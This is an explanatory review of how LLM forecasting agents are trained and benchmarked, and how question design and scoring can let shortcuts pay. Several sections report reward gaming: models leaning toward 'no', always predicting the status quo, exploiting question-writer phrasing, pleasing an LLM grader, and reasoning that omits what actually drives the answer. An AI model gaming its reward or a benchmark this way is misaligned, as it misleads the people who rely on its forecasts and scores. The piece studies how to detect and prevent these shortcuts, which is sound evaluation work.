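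One of the published examples shows how an outcome reward can discourage research. The question was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained agent started from recalled information about Trump's first term, and its estimate had fallen to 8% before its third and last search. That search found an April article about current negotiations, and the estimate rose to 75%. The agent then read that Trump had to be physically present and submitted 20%.

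The answer was "no", so the forecast scored 0.04. If the agent had skipped the last search and submitted 8%, it would have scored 0.006. The search made the reward worse even though it corrected the agent's badly outdated beliefs. GRPO gives every part of an answer the same advantage, so it can't reinforce the search while penalizing only the final number. On questions that usually resolve "no", an agent that ignores news of possible change will often score better than one that finds it.

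Ye and colleagues separated the two skills more cleanly. They saved the articles their agent found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. Every model did better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on a Brier score summed over all possible answers. The agent had therefore learned to find more useful evidence.

A larger gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. When both models had the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. It was also 0.035 better when both saw only the question, so more than half of that gain appeared without any articles.

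Given only the question, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for spreading probability evenly over the answers. The trained model scored 0.765, barely better than an even spread. Much of the 0.035 improvement may have come from the model learning not to be overconfident about questions it knew nothing about, which is sensible but isn't insight into the events.

Mantic's result is similar. Afifi and colleagues report that training added about 7 points when the prompt included research on the question and about 3 when it didn't.

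Forecasts can also get worse when a model searches less. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies articles during training instead of letting the model search. The trained agent made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on one benchmark but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another. Training never rewarded this agent for searching, so it can't have made fewer calls because it learned which searches are worthwhile.

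### Has anyone caught a model learning a shortcut?

Researchers have directly observed overconfidence, "Unknown" answers and constant forecasts of 50%. The evidence that models trained on real questions drift toward the yes-rate or learn the habits of question writers is mostly indirect. Bereket and Leskovec's artificial experiment shows that a model can learn yes-rates from the reward, but yes-rates were all there was to learn in that experiment.

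The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Chandak and colleagues. They trained one copy of their model on 30,000 generated questions, many of which gave away the answer, and another copy on 30,000 questions with the giveaways removed. The first copy got worse at forecasting and the second improved. The researchers suggest that the first copy may have learned shortcuts that would not work on clean validation questions. The experiment showed that the giveaways did harm, but it did not show what the model had learned from them.

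Another of their experiments suggests that some of what a model learns is tied to the question format. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold barely helped on open-ended ones, raising the Brier-style score from −0.009 to 0.004, where higher is better. Training on the same number of open-ended questions raised it to 0.086 but didn't improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. General skill at weighing evidence should have carried over better from each format to the other, while a lean toward "no" would help only on yes/no questions. The model could also have needed practice with each kind of answer, so the result doesn't prove that it learned to lean toward "no".

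Consistency tests of the finished OpenForecaster offer a further hint of a lean toward "no". By one measure, training improved the model's consistency on nine of ten tests. The exception was the test of whether the chances it gives an event and its opposite add up to 100%, on which violations grew by 46%. A model that leans toward "no" on both questions will give a total below 100%. But the published figures don't show whether the totals were too low or too high, so the model could have leaned toward "yes" or become more erratic.

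*FutureWorld*, by contrast, reports that its models had improved in most subject areas after eight days of training, which the researchers take as a sign of better general reasoning. A lean toward "no" would produce the same pattern if questions in most areas resolve "no" more often than "yes". But the models, which had trained only on yes/no questions, also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numeric ones. A lean toward "no" can't explain that improvement, though better searching or learning to look up the odds could.

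## How can training questions be built so that shortcuts do not pay?

A trainer often can't tell whether a model has learned to forecast events or has only learned patterns in the questions, but can choose questions so that a particular shortcut doesn't raise the model's score. Every method of doing this leaves some shortcuts that still work, and several teach the model something false.

### Balancing the answers

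The simplest remedy is to train on equal numbers of questions that resolve "yes" and "no". Giving every question the same forecast p then yields an average Brier score of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)², which is best at p = 50%. The model can improve on that score only by distinguishing questions likely to resolve "yes" from those likely to resolve "no".

To balance a set, the trainer can discard surplus "no" questions, repeat "yes" questions or give "yes" questions more weight. If 20% of 1,000 questions resolve "yes", discarding leaves only 400 questions. Repeating a question makes its answer easier to memorise.

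All three methods teach the wrong prior. Suppose a clue appears in 70% of questions that resolve "yes" and 30% of those that resolve "no". On a balanced set, the best forecast is 70% when the clue is present and 30% when it is absent. In a tournament where 20% of questions resolve "yes", those forecasts score 0.21, which is worse than the 0.16 from forecasting 20% every time without knowing the clue.

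The trainer can correct this by multiplying the odds of each forecast by the ratio of the real prior odds to the training prior odds. If t is the yes-rate of the training set and b is the real one,

corrected odds = forecast odds × [b/(1 − b)] ÷ [t/(1 − t)]

On a balanced set the training odds are 1, and at b = 0.20 the real odds are 0.25, so the correction multiplies each forecast's odds by 0.25. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33, which become 0.58, or about 37%. A forecast of 30% becomes 10%. With both forecasts corrected, the model in the example scores 0.143 and beats the constant forecast.

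| Forecast learned on a balanced set | Corrected for b = 0.20 | Corrected for b = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 70% | 37% | 53% |
| 90% | 69% | 82% |

The two yes-rates come from Metaculus' AI tournaments in the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The trainer has to guess the next tournament's yes-rate, just like a forecaster who gives every question the same probability.

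The correction also assumes that training and tournament questions with the same outcome look alike. Discarding "no" questions at random preserves this similarity, but adding "yes" questions written from news of the outcome breaks it, because those questions contain details that tournament questions lack. For example, a model might learn to predict 95% whenever a question contains an oddly exact figure. The correction would lower that only to 83%, although the figure may mean nothing in a tournament question.

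Rewording half the questions at random so that yes and no swap also balances the answers, and it needs no correction because it doesn't change how likely each event is. But a forecaster can still raise its score by always predicting the status quo.

### Has anyone tested balancing?

The closest test comes from finance. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to predict whether announced takeovers would go through. About 84% did, and roughly 13% collapsed without a higher bid, the outcome that costs investors money. The researchers repeated these failed deals in the training data until they made up about 20% of it.

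The forecasts' scores come from a version of the Brier score that gives good and bad outcomes equal total weight, and lower is better. The model scored 0.170 without the repetition and 0.151 with it. Heavier repetition, which would have raised the share of costly failures to about 23%, gave 0.163, though the difference from 0.151 could be due to chance.

This result is weaker support for balancing than it appears, because a score that weights both outcomes equally rewards a model for forecasting as if they were equally common. When Jajal and colleagues split the score into its parts, the whole improvement from 0.170 to 0.151 was in calibration, and the part that measures discrimination did not change. Repeating the failed deals therefore moved the probabilities without making the model noticeably better at telling risky deals from safe ones. The same shift could have worsened the ordinary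 Brier score.

The experiment also shows why trainers hesitate to discard questions. Training on only half of the 1,244 deals worsened the score to 0.177, more than leaving out the repetition did.

The model in this study learned from worked examples, and even the heavier repetition left the numbers far from equal. No study from 2026 seems to have compared balanced and unbalanced questions in outcome-based training on general events, so the case for balancing questions in that kind of training relies on the arithmetic.

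*FutureWorld* balances its questions by topic but not by answer. It generates about 2,047 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500, spread as evenly as possible over subject areas, with only one question from each cluster of similar ones. This keeps a single area from dominating the reward. But one of its questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a certain day. If most areas contain many questions like that, where "no" is the likely answer, a model can earn more reward in all of them by leaning toward "no".

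### Pairs that resolve in opposite ways

A stricter form of balancing gives every question a near copy with the opposite answer. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3.3%. One question asks whether it will exceed 3.2% and the other whether it will exceed 3.4%. A model that gives both the same probability can't average a Brier score better than 0.25. The topic, source and phrasing are the same, so the model can improve on that score only by using the detail that differs.

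The trainer has to know the outcome to choose the pair, which causes a problem. In this example, the thresholds always lie on either side of the true figure. If economists had expected 2.8%, a sensible forecaster might have given a 5% chance to inflation above 3.2% and 2% to inflation above 3.4%. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.45, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 for answering 50% to both. A model trained on such pairs learns that the true figure is always close to the threshold, but this isn't the case when people set thresholds in advance. The odds correction can't fix this, because the "yes" questions in the pairs don't resemble ordinary "yes" questions.

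Paleka and colleagues call pairing a partial fix for questions generated from news. They found that it still produced questions nobody would have asked beforehand, such as the question about a body in a trash can on Omira Street. Adding a twin that names a different street would balance the answers but still penalise a forecaster who sensibly gave both a tiny probability. Editing can also leave traces in the wording, such as the phrase "someone other than" in the question about the hush money trial.

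*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on events whose outcomes the model already remembers, such as the success of SpaceX's third Starship launch in March 2024. The method keeps the question but changes the evidence. The trainer picks a date when the outcome was still uncertain, say when a model would have put the chance of success at 60%. The model in training sees real articles up to that date and invented ones after it. The invented articles might report trouble in an engine test, and in this version of events the launch fails.

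In such a set, the same question resolves "yes" with one batch of invented news and "no" with another, so neither memory nor the question's phrasing helps. But a language model writes the invented articles with the outcome already given, so they may foreshadow it more plainly than real news does, or have a style that shows they are invented. Lee and colleagues recommend checking the articles' consistency and style. They haven't tested the idea on forecasting, though they cite work on question answering in which altered documents made models rely more on the text provided.

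They also suggest avoiding invented news by asking which of two things will do better. In an experiment they cite, Wen and colleagues had models predict which of two research ideas would perform better on a benchmark. Untrained models were right about 50% of the time. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model was right on 77% of 1,500 later pairs. If the trainer shuffles the order of each pair, both answers are equally common, so no correction is needed. The model could still have learned something superficial, such as a preference for the idea with the more ambitious description.

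### Questions without a list of answers

On a yes/no question, bad reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Chandak and colleagues give this as a reason for using open-ended questions, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister. Suppose a model reasons carefully on half its attempts and guesses on the rest. If careful reasoning is right 65% of the time on yes/no questions and guessing is right 50% of the time, then 43% of the correct answers come from guesses. If those rates are 20% and 2% on open-ended questions, only 9% of the correct answers come from guesses.

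OpenForesight is a training set built from news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote three questions per article, each with background, resolution criteria and a short answer taken from the article. A second model then checked the questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions for each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Drop those that are invalid or that the article doesn't clearly answer | 295,274 |
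| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop those that give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop unsuitable types of answer, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep those that resolve after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The fourth step rewrote or rejected about 90% of the questions that contained the answer, and a search for the answer's exact words caught the rest. Such a search would miss a background note that describes the winner without naming her. To check the finished set, the researchers gave another model each question with its source article, and that model found the expected answer 95% of the time.

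Training made the model's forecasts worse when the questions contained giveaways, but improved them once the giveaways were removed. A copy trained on only 10,000 questions that had passed every filtering step did better than the one trained on 30,000 with just the giveaways removed, and needed a third of the training steps. The comparison doesn't show which of the other filtering steps helped, and the 10,000 questions all came from *Forbes*, so the choice of outlet may also have contributed.

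Open-ended questions can also give away information. The one about Ukraine asks who will be confirmed "by 17 July 2025", which is the date of the article reporting the result. This wording implies that parliament will confirm somebody by then, so the open-ended format removes the yes/no guess partly by giving away its answer. A forecaster a month earlier might have doubted there would be a vote at all.

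Lucky guesses are also still possible. About 1% of the answers are months, which a blind guess gets right one time in twelve. Names of people make up about 45% of the answers and places another 20%, but even on questions about people, a model can do fairly well by naming whoever is most famous.

Because open-ended training alone didn't help on Metaculus' yes/no questions, Chandak and colleagues tried a mixture of 10,000 questions of each kind. This gave the best compromise, improving results on both kinds. For the final model, they therefore added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions to the 52,000 open-ended ones. They put the two kinds in separate batches, because random mixing would have left fewer than ten Metaculus questions in each batch of 256. They found this separation crucial for good results on yes/no questions.

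Adding yes/no questions again rewards a model for leaning toward "no". If the 2,000 questions resolved like those in Metaculus' main feed, about 1,400 of the answers were "no". The model was trained on all 2,000 together at the end of each pass through the data. Rewording half of the questions so that "yes" became "no" and vice versa would have removed the reward.

### Different outlets for training and testing

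A model can learn the habits of a particular newspaper, such as which events it tends to report. Chandak and colleagues trained on questions from *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. They used questions from the *Guardian* to make design choices, and questions from Al Jazeera, *Time*, the *Independent*, Fox News and NDTV for the final test. A stronger model wrote the questions for the *Guardian* set and the final test.

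Separating the outlets keeps a habit learned in training from raising the test score and helps the trainer avoid choosing a version of the model that relies on that habit, but the model can still learn it. Habits that come from the instructions to the question writer can still raise the score, because the researchers produced all three sets the same way.

Testing on questions from a different source is stricter than testing on later questions from the same source. Training on Polymarket events cut the Brier score of Ye and colleagues' agent by 14% on later Polymarket events. It also cut the score by 14%, from 0.612 to 0.528, on FutureX, a separate benchmark that draws on many websites. Exploiting habits peculiar to Polymarket's question writers should have helped less on FutureX. But correcting general overconfidence would help on both, so the result doesn't show that the agent learned only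 about events.

### Writing questions before the answers exist

If a question is written before an event happens, its writer can't copy the outcome into it. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) recreated this condition for past events by freezing a collection of news at a certain date and generating yes/no questions from it about what would happen next. A separate model then looked up the answers in later sources. Their 5,120 training questions covered forecasts made between July 2024 and January 2025. The method works only if the model that writes the questions hasn't learned in training what happened after the freeze date.

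Training improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 later questions from the same generator, and from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written Metaculus questions. If the model had mainly learned patterns specific to the generator, its score should have improved more on the generator's questions. But a learned lean toward "no" would carry over to Metaculus. If 30% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", forecasting 30% on every question would have scored 0.21, which is more than half of the way from 0.247 to 0.179.

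Turtel and colleagues also discarded questions whose answers the second model couldn't establish with confidence, which may have removed more questions with "no" answers than with "yes" answers.

*FutureWorld* trains a model on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot leak into the questions. At 8 p.m., the model forecasts events due to resolve the next day, and the system stores the model's searches, reasoning and probabilities. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, assigns the rewards and updates the model.

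Waiting brings back the problem of questions that can't be settled. Over five days, an average of 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer on time, and the system dropped them. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some websites were slow to publish. If all the missing answers were "no", dropping those questions would raise a yes-rate of 20% to 31%. The researchers suggest finding ways to use late answers, which would reduce this distortion and waste fewer questions.

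The one-day wait also favours habitually predicting the status quo. Longer deadlines would lower the scores this habit earns, but the trainer would have to wait months for each reward.

Trainers can avoid waiting for questions to resolve by rewarding something other than the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy trained a model on the market prices of Polymarket questions that were still open. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the forecasting agent's work, without using outcomes or prices. The agent works in stages and writes a summary of its beliefs after each one. The grader scores every stage on its searching, use of evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. If the agent invents a fact, it receives −1 regardless of its other grades.

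With this reward, leaning toward "no" earns nothing unless the grader approves of it. On 126 Polymarket questions from late summer 2026, the agent's Brier score improved from 0.162 to 0.147 during this stage of training, while the market scored 0.134. After training, the agent picked the right side on one fewer question, so the gain came from better probabilities. A second training algorithm with the same grader reached only 0.160.

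The agent may learn to please the grader. Chai and colleagues justify their method with a check of 150 forecasting attempts on 30 live questions, where attempts with reasoning errors were right about as often as attempts without them. They take this as evidence that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. It could equally mean that the errors they look for don't matter much to accuracy. If so, rewarding their absence would make the arguments tidier without improving the forecasts. The improved scores are evidence against this explanation, but 30 questions are too few to settle it.

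### Does the order of the questions matter?

The answer to one training question can also reveal the answer to another. If a model trains on "Who will win the election?" and later on "Who will win the primaries?", it can answer the second by remembering the answer to the first. Paleka and colleagues use this example to explain why shuffling the training data rewards memory. Training on the questions once, in date order, prevents this, because the model has then learned only about earlier events.

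A drawback of sorting questions by date is that the model practises forecasting a few weeks ahead with fresh knowledge, whereas its users may want to know about next year. By the time it reaches a question about June, for example, it has just learned what happened in May. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that directly penalises memorising outcomes, but they don't have one.

The order may matter less in practice than this suggests. Chandak and colleagues trained in date order and in random order and found no notable difference. Their final run shuffled the questions within each format and went through them five times, and the model still improved on events from after the training period. However, each of their open-ended questions came from a different article, so few may have revealed the answer to another. They could also have missed a small effect, because they had 207 validation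 questions and the model answered about a fifth correctly, which gives a standard error of close to 3 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues had their agent forecast each event at several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Each event had the same outcome at every date, so the agent could have earned rewards by remembering it. Still, training on several dates per event gave better forecasts of new events than training on one.

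## How can a benchmark detect shortcuts and stop rewarding them?

Benchmarks often report calibration alongside the Brier score, but good calibration doesn't rule out a shortcut. In Paleka and colleagues' example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, a forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance will look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them will become pope. A better-informed forecaster who gives five front-runners 10% each will look miscalibrated, because either one of the five wins (20%) or none does (0%).

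Over many conclaves, the front-runners would win about as often as a good forecaster predicts, so that forecaster's measured miscalibration would shrink. The constant forecaster would still look perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the cardinals.

### Two forecasters with the same score

Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes". One forecaster has noticed a phrase that question writers tend to use when the answer is "yes". He gives 50% to the 50 questions that contain it and 10% to the others. Another forecaster ignores the wording and uses news articles to pick out 50 questions, then gives those 50% and the others 10%. For each forecaster, 25 of the 50 questions given 50% resolve "yes", as do 5 of the 50 given 10%.

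| Test | Phrase-watcher | News-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Error removed compared with always saying 30% | 19% | 19% |
| Brier score on questions that resolved "yes" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Brier score on questions that resolved "no" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brier score when combined with a question-only classifier | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Brier score after the tester removes the phrase | 0.25 | 0.17 |
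| Average total for a question and its opposite | 60% | 100% |
| Brier score without news articles | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average movement when the articles say the reverse | 0 points | 40 points |

The top four results are identical because both forecasters gave the same probabilities and had the same luck. A tester can't distinguish the forecasters using only their forecasts and the outcomes. The tester has to bring in other information or change what the forecasters see.

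The combined forecast assumes that the classifier has found the phrase and that, among questions with the same answer, the phrase and the news are unrelated. Under these assumptions, adding the classifier improves the news-reader's forecasts but not the phrase-watcher's, because the phrase-watcher already uses the phrase. Without articles, the news-reader forecasts 30% on every question and does worse, as expected of a forecaster who relies on the news.

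### Choosing what to beat

A skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on a reference forecast, so the choice of reference determines which shortcuts it can detect. If the reference always forecasts the overall share of questions that resolve yes, a forecaster who has learned only that share gets no credit. But a forecaster can still beat this reference by learning that the share differs between, say, tournament questions and questions written from news stories after the fact.

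Comparing forecasters with a status quo rule, such as repeating the last value or applying a historical rate of change, can expose those who only predict that things will stay the same. But a forecaster can easily beat a crude rule by memorising a slightly better rate for each question template. Using a classifier that sees only the question text as the baseline exposes many shortcuts based on wording, but it also reduces the credit given to forecasters who know real base rates.

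Any forecaster looks better when compared with a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues note that researchers built elaborate neural networks to predict numerical series, and that a carefully tuned single-layer linear model later matched many of the leading ones.

The market price is a much stronger reference, but an overall score against it can hide large differences across price ranges. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without showing them the prices. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall skill score of −0.068, slightly worse than the market. It beat the market when the price was within 10 points of 50% (+0.301), but did much worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90% (−0.692).

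Part of the contrast arises because the skill score divides a forecaster's added error by the market's Brier score. If an event has a 3% chance and the market prices it at 3%, the market's expected Brier score is 0.029. A forecaster who is 12 points too high adds 0.014 to that and gets a skill score of −0.49. The same 12-point mistake on a coin flip also adds 0.014, but the skill score is only −0.06.

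Leaning toward "no" probably explains little of Claude's lead on the uncertain markets. Suppose contracts priced at 45% resolve "yes" 37% of the time, a gap about as large as that for single-name contracts on Kalshi. Lowering every forecast to 37% would then earn a skill score of 0.03, a tenth of Claude's. Leaked articles are a more serious worry, because search engines' date filters are unreliable. Lee and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for these groups.

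### Scores for separate groups

Splitting results by outcome exposes a forecaster who never predicts "yes", but scoring only the questions that resolved "yes" rewards forecasters who predict "yes" too often. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem in public life, where people judge forecasters mainly after a disaster, so always predicting calamity is a worthwhile strategy.

Averaging the "yes" and "no" scores doesn't remove the problem. If 30% of questions resolve "yes", a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.49 on those and 0.09 on the rest, an average of 0.29. A constant 50% scores 0.25 on both, so it gets the better score even though it is the less accurate forecast. Similarly, if a tester averages the scores for questions where the status quo broke and those where it held, a forecaster who raises every probability of change will score better.

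*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping questions by forecast instead. For example, the tester collects all the questions that got about 10% and checks how many resolved "yes". This doesn't reward false alarms, but it is a calibration check, so it has the same gaps as the conclave example.

It is safer to group questions by something the tester knew before the outcome, such as the topic, the deadline or the market price. A proper score stays proper within each group, because forecasts can't affect which group a question falls into. To test forecasters on surprises, a benchmark could separately report scores on questions where a status quo rule gave change a 20–50% chance. Some of these events will happen and some won't, so forecasters who overstate the chance of change will still lose points when it doesn't happen.

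### Asking the opposite question

The forecaster that relies on phrasing gives 10% on half the questions, and would also give 10% if asked whether the event will *not* happen. The two forecasts should add up to 100%, but they add up to 20%. Asking both a question and its opposite therefore catches any lean toward "yes" or "no" that ignores the question's meaning.

A tester learns more from the direction of an error than from its size. *OptimismBench* (2026) used inverted pairs of questions to test whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones. Ordinary calibration measures can't show this because they ignore the sign of each error. All 16 models were significantly biased. Fourteen were optimistic, and only Anthropic's most advanced models were pessimistic.

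A forecaster can pass the test of opposites, which checks that the probabilities of an outcome and its opposite total 100%, by always saying 50% or always predicting the status quo. An optimist who adds 10 points to the good outcome and takes 10 from the bad one also passes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to ten kinds of related questions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Some sets pair a question with a paraphrase of it, or pair two events where one implies the other. Others combine two events with "and" or "or", or include the probability of one event if the other happens. The researchers gave each forecasting system up to 5,000 such sets and asked every question separately.

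To put all the violations on one scale, they treat the forecasts as prices and work out the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. At 10% for an event and 10% for its opposite, a trader can buy both contracts for 20 cents and will certainly collect a dollar. For forecasts p and r on a question and its opposite, the guaranteed profit against their standard automated market is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

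The guaranteed profit is zero when p + r = 1. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, the threshold at which the researchers count a failure, and 1.02 for the phrase-watcher's 10% and 10%. The formula also gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%. The pairs 89% and 1%, and 50% and 60%, both miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six times as large for the first pair. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the test of opposites on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms.

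### Does consistency go with accuracy?

More consistent models tended to forecast better. Across 12 to 14 systems, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Some of this correlation only reflects that better models are better at most things, since errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55.

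The individual checks varied widely in how well they tracked accuracy. The most informative one on platform questions requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92. The test of opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where the more consistent systems were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

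Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% passes three of the checks. By the rules they set out, it passes four more, including the separate checks for "and" and "or". It fails the multiplication check, since 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. The three checks that a constant 50% fails were also the three most closely related to accuracy on the news questions, when the checks were scored by guaranteed profit. A benchmark meant to catch this shortcut should rely on those three.

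The researchers then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini a question along with related questions, adjusted the probabilities so that no trader betting at them could guarantee a profit, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. This makes sense because averaging a 60% forecast with the 50% implied by the answer to the opposite question adds no new information. The researchers warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

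Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both accuracy and consistency in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They trained a second model to read a forecaster's reasoning and answers for a group of related questions, then revise all the answers. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

Consistency alone doesn't explain the gain. An untrained model given the same task produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were 4% less accurate than the originals. The training objective included the Brier score on resolved questions, so the trained model could have learned patterns specific to ForecastBench. But a simple correction toward the yes-rate probably explains little of the gain, because a version without access to the reasoning improved the score by only 2.7%, compared with 9.3% for the version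 with access, and a standard recalibration made the score slightly worse. Running the forecaster more times may explain a good part of the gain, since averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%.

### Taking the evidence away

If a forecaster uses the news, changing the news should change the forecast. The simplest test is to remove the news altogether. When Ye and colleagues removed the articles in their AlphaBet experiment, the trained model's score worsened by 0.137 and the untrained model's by 0.115, so the trained model had relied more on the articles.

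An average score that stays the same with or without evidence isn't proof of a shortcut, because evidence can help on some questions and hurt on others. In *TimeSeek*, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on political questions without web search (a skill score of −0.005) but did much worse with it (−0.484). The tester should measure how far each forecast moves as well as the average score.

A tester who wants to know what a forecast depends on should change the evidence as well as read the explanation. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles one at a time from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. Some of the shifts may be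 noise, since each probability averaged only three answers.

A larger model from the same family often had its answer before it started reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of test questions, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model may have been answering from habit, but it could also have used the articles in the prompt without writing anything down.

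Reversing the evidence is a harder test. Sarfati and colleagues inserted one misleading article, written by another model, into the prompts for 489 questions. The forecaster adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of the questions, and mentioned but resisted it on 15%. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a model gave a 15% chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025. Five invented articles about missing reserves raised its estimate to 95%.

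These models treat almost any relevant article as strong evidence, so they would pass a test that only checks whether forecasts respond to the news, even though they judge it poorly. A better test would include changes to the articles that should not affect the forecast. For example, five copies of one report should move a forecast no more than one copy does.

Other models respond too little. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared how models and the crowd on Metaculus reacted to 1,613 news items. The models often moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. They were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and saw only a short snippet of each news item, which may be why they reacted so differently from the models that read whole articles. Using the crowd as the standard avoids penalizing a sensible forecast because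 something unlikely happened later, but a model could get a perfect score by copying the crowd.

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) argues that the size of an update means little without its starting point. Suppose two forecasters both reach 80% after a resignation, one from 50% and the other from 75% after reading the earlier signs correctly. The second is the better forecaster, despite moving only 5 points to the first's 30.

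### Scoring forecasters against each other

Benchmarks can also change how much a shortcut raises a score. On a yes/no question, a Metaculus peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else, averaged over the time the question is open. A spot peer score uses only the forecasts at one moment, and a head-to-head score compares two participants. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so the difficulty cancels out.

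A shortcut that everyone uses also cancels out in peer scores. Suppose leaning toward "no" improves the log score by 0.1 per question. The only entrant who does this gains 10 peer points per question. If nine-tenths of the rivals do the same, the gain is 1 point, and if all of them do, it is zero.

Peer scores keep a common shortcut from deciding the ranking, but they don't reduce the incentive to learn it. Adopting the shortcut adds 10 points to an entrant's score however many rivals use it, and an entrant who doesn't use it when nine-tenths of rivals do loses 9 points.

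A shortcut that few people know about keeps its full value, as the spikes on whole numbers did until Metaculus changed the question format.

Average head-to-head scores can also hide how a team earned its points. In spring 2026, the professionals beat the bot team on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the two sides finished almost level. A team could produce the same pattern by always giving unlikely outcomes a little more probability than its opponent did, which would bring small losses on most questions and large gains on a few. Publishing the results by market price or historical rate would show whether the bots foresaw particular surprises.

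### Test sets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no"

No constant forecast can beat 50% on a balanced test set, just as on a balanced training set. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) built a balanced test set from Polymarket. Of 3,427 resolved markets, 83% had ended in "no". The test used 216 of them, 106 that resolved "yes" and 110 "no". Models made their forecasts the day before each market closed, using only Reddit posts from before that date.

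Balancing a benchmark changes the true odds, as it does in training. A forecaster who knows Polymarket well would start from a 17% chance of yes. Answering 17% to every question in the balanced set scores 0.35, far worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing gets by always answering 50%.

The way the researchers chose the markets also hurts forecasters who study each event. The researchers kept a much larger share of the markets that resolved "yes" than of those that resolved "no". If the choice was otherwise random, it multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 4.8. Among markets where a well-calibrated forecaster says 40%, about 76% of those included in the test resolved "yes". The forecaster scores 0.31 on these by saying 40%, but someone who knows how the researchers built the set can say 76% and improve the score to 0.18.

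Market prices have the same disadvantage, because traders were betting on the world outside the test. A model that leans toward "yes" could therefore appear to beat the market. The distortion is small when prices are close to 0 or 100%.

*HINDCAST* has another filter that depends on the answer. Before the balancing step, a language model searched the Reddit archive and rated how strongly the posts supported the side that turned out to be right, and the researchers kept only markets where that support was strong. If this removed cases where the discussion pointed the wrong way, the test rewards forecasters for trusting Reddit more than they should. The filter may partly explain why access to Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models.

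A tester can undo the balancing by weighting each "yes" question by 0.34 and each "no" question by 1.63, which restores the original proportions. Always answering 17% then scores 0.14 again. Weighting can't recover the markets that the evidence filter removed. Reversing a random half of the questions, as trainers can do, avoids these problems.

### Live questions and new sources

Live questions prevent leaks, but a model can still raise its score by leaning toward "no", or by predicting no change when the deadlines are short. Longer deadlines delay the scores, though consistency checks can partly make up for the delay. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by or in 2028, and testers can already score a model's consistency on them.

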